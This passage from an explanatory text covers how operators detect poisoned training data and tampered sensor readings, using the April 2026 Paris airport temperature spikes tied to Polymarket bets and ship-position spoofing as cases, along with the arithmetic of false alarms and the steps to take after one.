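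Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues calculate the share of records that a screen removes from each group, and an operator can do the same. Suppose a screen removes 50 out of 1,000 contributors, which looks like a modest 5%. If 20 of them are among the 50 contributors over 75, the screen has removed 40% of the oldest group and only about 3% of everyone else. A full test could go as follows:

1. Define the groups that matter, such as age bands, rare activities, remote weather stations and days of extreme heat.
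2. Run the screen on data that somebody has verified, and record the share it removes or relabels in each group.
3. Add known poison to a copy of the data, including some designed to pass the screen, and record the share of poison removed.
4. Train one model on all the verified data, one on what the screen leaves, and one on a random selection of the same size.
5. Compare their accuracy in each group.

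The random selection shows how much of the loss comes from having less data. Repeating the test at several settings shows how many honest records from each group the operator discards for each additional false record caught.

Many systems don't record age or disability, often for good privacy reasons. Their operators can instead recruit volunteers from the groups at risk and run the volunteers' recordings through the screen.

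The operator can set suspect records aside instead of deleting them straight away, then ask the contributor to repeat the recording or compare a weather reading with an independent instrument. If somebody later confirms that a recording of an 80-year-old's slow walk is genuine, the operator can return it to the training set and add it to the trusted data, which helps the screen recognise similar recordings as genuine.

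## Checking live readings and acting on an alarm

Screening a training set can take weeks, but a live reading may determine a payment or enter a forecast within minutes. Operators therefore use consistency checks, which compare each reading with what is physically possible, with the sensor's past readings or with other sensors. A suspected tampering case in Paris in April 2026 gives some idea of how well these checks work against human attackers.

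### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket, a website for betting on real-world events, let people bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris, as measured by one automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April, the temperature there reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar spike on 6 April had also set that day's high.

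One trader had bet $119 that the high on 15 April would not be 18 °C, and made a profit of $21,398. The stake was about 20 times the trader's usual one, as NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports. The price of the bet implies that the market gave it a chance of about

119 / (119 + 21,398) = 0.55%,

or one in 180. With so many people betting on Polymarket, somebody probably wins at such odds honestly all the time. The win was a good reason to inspect the sensor, but it doesn't prove that anyone touched it.

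People outside the weather service noticed the spikes quickly. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company, had set up phone alerts for extreme swings and received one on 6 April, according to The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that members of the weather association Infoclimat also flagged both spikes. After the first spike, people on Infoclimat's forum considered user error among other explanations, and they considered the bets only after the second.

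Press accounts disagree on the details. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) passes on figures from the French broadcaster BFMTV, and Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, gives a different date for the second spike:

| Account | First spike, 6 April | Second spike |
|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times | up 4 °C in the evening | 15 April, 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes |
| The Spokesman-Review | about 18 to 21 °C at 7 pm | 15 April, about 16 °C at 9 pm, 22 °C at 9:30 and 16 °C at 10 |
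| Kennedy and colleagues | to 22 °C around 7 pm, flagged around 9:30 pm | 15 April, 22 °C |
| Ta Nea | up about 4 °C in 12 minutes, to 22.5 °C | 15 April, 18 to 22 °C for a few minutes |
| Mealha | up 4 °C in 12 minutes, past 22 °C | 19 April |

The date of 19 April is probably a mix-up, because Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a different airport that day. Mealha also puts the profit on 6 April at almost €30,000, whereas Kennedy and colleagues give $14,000 for that day and $20,000 for the other. Mealha's figure may be the two combined. The differences in temperature are harder to resolve without the station's log. They matter little for judging whether the spikes were odd, but an investigator matching the spikes with bets or camera footage needs times to the minute.

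The cause was still under investigation at the latest report, and the popular theory that somebody used a hair dryer remains unconfirmed. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with a data-processing system. It told DL News that it had relied on physical findings on one instrument and an analysis of the data. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an inquiry on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The same notice announced that ANJ had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) reported on 21 August that Polymarket was contesting the block, and still described the manipulation as alleged.

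If somebody did tamper with the sensor, they were targeting a betting rule, not a learned model. The rule was unusually easy to influence because a single reading can set the day's maximum. If the station takes a reading every six minutes, or 240 a day, two readings that are 5 °C too high raise the day's average by 2 × 5 / 240, or 0.04 °C. The spike on 15 April raised the maximum by 3.1 °C.

### Checking the spike

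A range check rejects readings outside what is normal for a site. Data.gouv.fr's *Fiche climatologique* lists an average April high of 15.8 °C and an April record of 28.6 °C for the airport, so 21.9 °C passes easily. The other common checks compare the reading with something else.

**Rate of change.** The temperature on 15 April rose by

(21.9 − 16.9) / 12 = 0.42 °C per minute,

or 25 °C an hour, at a time of day when it normally falls. Whether an alarm goes off still depends on how the operator wrote the rule. A rule meant to catch a loose wire might reject only jumps of more than 3 °C from one minute to the next, and a steady rise of 0.42 °C a minute would pass. A second limit of 3 °C in 15 minutes would catch it. The operator can set such limits from the station's archive, with a looser one for falls, because the cold gust ahead of a thunderstorm can cool a place very quickly.

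**Neighbouring sensors.** The operator compares the reading with the median of nearby stations, after correcting for the usual difference between them. If the airport normally matches that median with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, a gap of 5 °C is more than six standard deviations. NPR cites an analysis by Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, which found that no other station in the area recorded the spike. This is the strongest evidence in the readings themselves, because regional warm air would have reached other thermometers.

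**Other physical quantities.** The drop in humidity is what one would expect if the air around the instruments really became warmer, so it is not further evidence of tampering. Stations usually report relative humidity, the amount of water vapour as a share of the most the air can hold, and warmer air can hold more. Heating air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding or removing water lowers its relative humidity by about 27%, for example from 60% to 44%.

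A hair dryer would have this effect, so the readings it produced could pass a check that compares temperature with humidity. If someone had typed a false number into the temperature record and relative humidity had stayed at 60%, the dew point, the temperature at which water vapour starts to condense, would have appeared to jump from about 9 to 14 °C. The humidity readings therefore suggest that real heat reached the instruments, but they don't show where it came from. Occasionally the cause is natural. In a heat burst, sinking air from a dying thunderstorm warms and dries a place within minutes, usually with strong winds that the station would also record.

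**The forecast.** The operator divides the gap between a reading and its forecast by the usual size of the forecast's errors:

z = (reading − forecast) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of past errors. If these follow a bell curve, |z| exceeds 3.9 about once in 10,000 readings. Suppose yesterday's forecast for 9 pm was 17 °C, with σ of 1.5 °C. The reading of 21.9 °C then has a z of 3.3, which is unusual but would not trigger an alarm at 3.9. A forecast that starts from the sensor's latest reading might give 16.8 °C for 12 minutes later, with σ of only 0.3 °C, and z is 17.

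The short-range forecast is much more sensitive, but it relies on the sensor's recent readings. An attacker who warms the sensor by 0.5 °C every 12 minutes would raise the reading by 5 °C in two hours while keeping z at about 2. The older forecast would not move with the false readings, and running both takes little computation.

### False positions

The same ideas apply to tracking data. Larger ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and heading by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and most airliners have a similar system. Someone with a transmitter can broadcast a false position for a ship, or interfere with satellite navigation so that a ship with an honest crew miscalculates its position. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals and often leaves a receiver with no position, while spoofing imitates them and produces a wrong one.

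Many false positions imply an impossible speed. If a cargo ship reports from a strait and two minutes later from an airport 40 km away, the reports imply a speed of 1,200 km/h and put the ship on land. A careful attacker can avoid both errors by moving the false position along a shipping lane at 25 km/h. The operator can then compare values from different instruments. A ship's position and speed normally come from its satellite receiver, but its heading comes from a compass. If the reported track goes round in circles while the heading stays north, the satellite position is probably wrong.

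Repeated patterns are another sign. Mark Harris's *Ghost Ships, Crop Circles, and Soft Gold* (2019) describes ships near Shanghai whose reported positions formed rings, as did tracks from cyclists' fitness apps in the area. Ships and bicycles have little in common except the satellite signals, so local interference is far more likely than captains coordinating false reports. If 40 ships jump to one airport in the same minute, the operator should suspect interference. If only one jumps, somebody may be falsifying that ship's messages. A track that repeats an earlier one exactly, including its small turns, may be a recording.

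Satellite radar can detect ships through clouds and at night. Bjorn Bergman's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021) describes false AIS tracks of warships, some of which he checked against satellite images that showed no ship at the reported place. Matching a radar image takes some care, because a moving ship appears displaced along the satellite's path by about

distance to the satellite × ship's speed towards or away from it / satellite's speed.

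At a distance of 850 km, with the ship moving at 5 m/s and the satellite at 7,500 m/s, the displacement is about 570 metres, so a strict matching rule would flag ships that broadcast their true positions. The satellite may also pass only every few days. A ship that appears in the image without broadcasting is weak evidence of an attack, since many fishing boats carry no AIS or have it switched off.

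An aircraft's reported position can be checked by timing the same radio message at several ground receivers. If the position implies that the message should reach one receiver 100 microseconds before another, but it reaches both at the same time, the position is wrong by many kilometres, because radio waves travel 30 km in 100 microseconds. A traffic service can compare a phone's reported speed with a roadside sensor, or with the phone's own accelerometer, which should register vibration in a moving car.

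Interference with satellite navigation has become common enough that an operator should plan for it. The maritime data company Windward estimated that it affected about 970 ships a day in and around the Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Aircraft had sent Sweden's transport agency 733 reports of interference by late August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023, though better reporting may explain part of that increase.

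A few false positions can greatly distort an analysis. If a ship on a 300 km voyage appears to jump to a point 60 km away and back five times, its recorded distance becomes about 900 km. A model that estimates fuel use from distance would then give three times the correct figure. Deleting the false positions corrects the distance but can remove ships from the data. If 40 of the 100 ships waiting outside a port disappear this way because of interference, a congestion model may wrongly show that the queue has shortened.

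### How many alarms are false

Checks on a large network produce many alarms even when they rarely go wrong. Take 500 stations with 240 readings a day each, and a check that raises one false alarm per 10,000 readings:

500 × 240 / 10,000 = 12 false alarms a day.

That makes 360 false alarms in a 30-day month. If there are also two real cases of tampering and the check catches both, only two of the 362 alarms, or 0.55%, are real. Someone who spends 20 minutes on each false alarm spends four hours a day on them, and will probably stop looking carefully after a few weeks.

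Requiring two signs can cut this down. For readings without tampering,

chance of both signs = chance of the first × chance of the second when the first is present.

Suppose the second sign is independent of the first and appears by chance in one reading in 100. Requiring both signs would then cut false alarms from 360 a month to 3.6, and about a third of all alarms would be real. If the second check were as strict as the first, there would be 0.036 false alarms a month, or one in a little over two years.

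Many pairs of checks are far from independent. A sudden jump sets off the rate check and usually moves the reading away from its short-range forecast. If the forecast check confirms half of the false rate alarms, 180 remain each month. Two instruments in one housing can both fail if their power supply fails. Comparing a station with its neighbours is a better way to find its faults, but a storm can set off alarms at several stations at once.

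The Straits Times reports that betting was double its usual level for the Paris spikes. Bets placed before a spike are much better evidence of tampering than the day's total, which can also rise because the weather really is unusual or because traders react within minutes when a reading jumps.

Requiring two signs also means missing some real cases. If each check independently catches 90% of them, requiring both catches 81%. An attacker can lower that figure much further, because defeating either check prevents the alarm. One solution is to delay a payment for a day after a single sign, and call out a technician only after two.

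An easier improvement is to use the threat model to choose which stations' alarms to investigate. If only one of the 500 stations decides a bet, its 7,200 readings a month produce about 0.7 false alarms, few enough for a person to look into each one.

### Attack, fault or real weather

An alarm means only that a reading is inconsistent with something. Before accusing anyone, the operator has to consider at least four explanations:

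| Explanation | Timing | Who gains | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | often recurs until repair, at hours that suit nobody | usually nobody | worn part, water or loose cable |
| Real change | follows a front, a storm or a local source of heat | perhaps somebody, by luck | sound instrument, and traces such as wet ground |
| Honest extreme | persists, or returns under similar conditions | perhaps the person measured | a repeat measurement agrees |
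| Tampering | often shortly before a decision or payment | somebody who acted beforehand | damage, access records, or nothing |

In Paris, both spikes came in the evening. The day's natural high had passed by then, so an attacker would have known what temperature to beat. Most traders also considered the result settled, so the odds against a higher temperature were very long. A fault could have happened at that hour twice by chance. So could a burst of warm air from a parked vehicle or jet engine at the airport, which no other station would record. The instrument's location, the wind direction and aircraft movement records would help to test the warm-air explanation.

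Motive helps investigators decide where to look. Hallali told The Straits Times that he watched the station closely because his firm certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport. People with money at stake are useful observers because they watch closely, but a trader who has just lost a bet also has a reason to call an accurate reading false. An honest winner has the same motive as a cheat, so investigators need evidence of access to tell them apart, such as a gate record or a phone's location near the station.

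Physical inspection can settle a case when the readings are inconclusive, but finding nothing does not rule out manipulation. Unlike the cut wires in Colorado, warm air leaves no trace if the attacker is careful. An insider may not need to touch the instrument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes gamblers in the 1920s who offered government weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures printed in newspapers. An inspector would have found nothing wrong with the thermometer, so comparing the printed temperatures with the original log would have been more useful.

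Genuine but extreme readings are particularly hard to judge in systems that measure people. An insurer that offers a discount for walking may flag a postal worker who takes 35,000 steps a day, and the discount gives that person a motive to fake the count. Asking for a second day's data from a different device is fairer and more informative than withholding the discount.

### What to do after an alarm

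The operator should first hold any output that would be hard to reverse. A bookmaker can wait two days before paying, and a company can postpone retraining its model. Mealha reports that Polymarket neither cancelled nor refunded the Paris bets, although it had suspended the settlement of other disputed bets before. An airport cannot wait, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the temperature for take-offs and landings. They need a replacement value at once and a warning about the suspect one.

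A replacement for the suspect reading has to come from other sources. If the median at nearby stations is 16.5 °C and the airport is usually 0.3 °C warmer, the operator can use 16.8 °C and state the larger uncertainty. The operator should choose the fallback in advance and check that it does not depend on the sensor it would replace. An attacker may also set off an alarm on purpose, either to get an uncompromised sensor excluded or to push the system onto a backup they have already tampered with, so the backup needs the same checks as the original.

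Next, before anybody cleans or repairs the instrument, the operator should photograph it and copy the raw readings, access records and camera footage. The raw readings are needed because correction may have removed the suspicious spike. Times should include the time zone, since Paris is two hours ahead of universal time in April. Records outside the operator's control can disappear quickly. The Paris trader deleted the account, and NPR recovered the list of bets from an internet archive. ANJ complained that Polymarket's platforms for French and European users had no system to verify users' identities, which makes it harder to connect a bet with a person at the sensor.

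The operator then removes the affected readings from the retraining data and from any figures calculated from them. A false maximum of 21.9 °C instead of 18.8 °C raises the average high for April by about 0.1 °C, and that average may later be used to train a demand forecast. Like suspect training records, the readings are better set aside than erased. If a model has already been retrained on them, the operator can restore the previous version.

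Spotify deleted half a million streams of Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" after a surge in listening coincided with suspicious bets that the song would reach number one, according to Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026). The bets gave Spotify a reason to examine plays that might otherwise have seemed to come from enthusiastic fans. Deleting streams risks removing those of real fans, some of whom will have found the song because it was suddenly popular.

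Finally, the operator should change the rule that made tampering pay. Polymarket moved its Paris bets to the airport at Le Bourget, but they still depended on one source, as critics quoted by Ta Nea objected. If the bets used the median of the highs at three stations, an attacker would have to tamper with two of them. Using hourly averages would help even with a single station. If the spike on 15 April made the readings 5 °C too high for 12 minutes, in an hour that would otherwise have averaged 16.9 °C, it would have raised that hour's average to only 17.9 °C, probably still below the afternoon's highest hourly average. To raise an hourly average by the full 5 °C, an attacker would have to keep the readings that much too high for the whole hour.

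Penalties deter less when investigators rarely find the culprit. The maximum penalty under French law is seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000, according to Ta Nea. Leaving prison aside, the expected fine exceeds a gain of about $34,000 only if the chance of paying it is above roughly one in ten. Limiting bet sizes reduces the gain whether or not anyone gets caught.

The incentive to tamper with weather sensors is growing. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that climate and weather bets on Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, are on pace for $1.1 billion a year. Kalshi will use data from The Weather Company to verify some of the results. That could help if the data come from several instruments, but it would add little if they come from the same airport thermometer. Someone with a heater may be able to raise that thermometer's reading, even though the article's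 headline calls these markets nearly impossible to insider trade.

### Small changes at many stations

The Paris spikes were easy to see because one sensor's reading changed sharply while the others stayed steady. An attacker who can alter many sensors does not need to make such an obvious change.

Suppose an operator averages the readings from five stations, all of which should read 17 °C, and flags any station that differs from the median of the others by more than 2 °C. An attacker who raises one station's reading by 5 °C moves the average by 1 °C and sets off the alarm. Raising all five readings by 1.5 °C moves the average by 1.5 °C without setting off the alarm, because the stations still agree. Rate checks do not help if the attacker spreads the change over a few hours, and a matching change to the humidity readings gets past the check on physical quantities.

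Stricter limits quickly produce too many false alarms to handle. Lowering the forecast limit from 3.9 to 2 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 22, or almost 5,500 false alarms a day in the network of 500 stations.

Another option is to combine many small gaps. If an attacker raises 100 stations by 0.3 standard deviations each, no single one looks odd. With independent forecast errors, however, the average of 100 gaps varies by only a tenth as much as a single gap, so the shift amounts to three standard deviations. The trouble is that weather forecasts tend to be wrong over a whole region at once. If the errors at any two stations have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average is

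√(1/100 + 0.99 × 0.25) ≈ 0.51

times that of a single station, and the same attack amounts to only 0.6 standard deviations. It looks like an ordinary day on which the forecast was slightly too cold. The altered inputs to GenCast were harder still to find, and the variance test that Imgrund and colleagues tried caught about 3% of them at best.

The operator can avoid the forecast errors by measuring the same air twice. A technician who visits randomly chosen stations with a calibrated thermometer could find a bias of half a degree, which a comparison with a station 10 km away would miss. If an attacker changes the numbers after they leave the station, the thermometer reading will still match the station's display, so the technician also needs to copy the readings stored in the instrument and compare them with the central archive.
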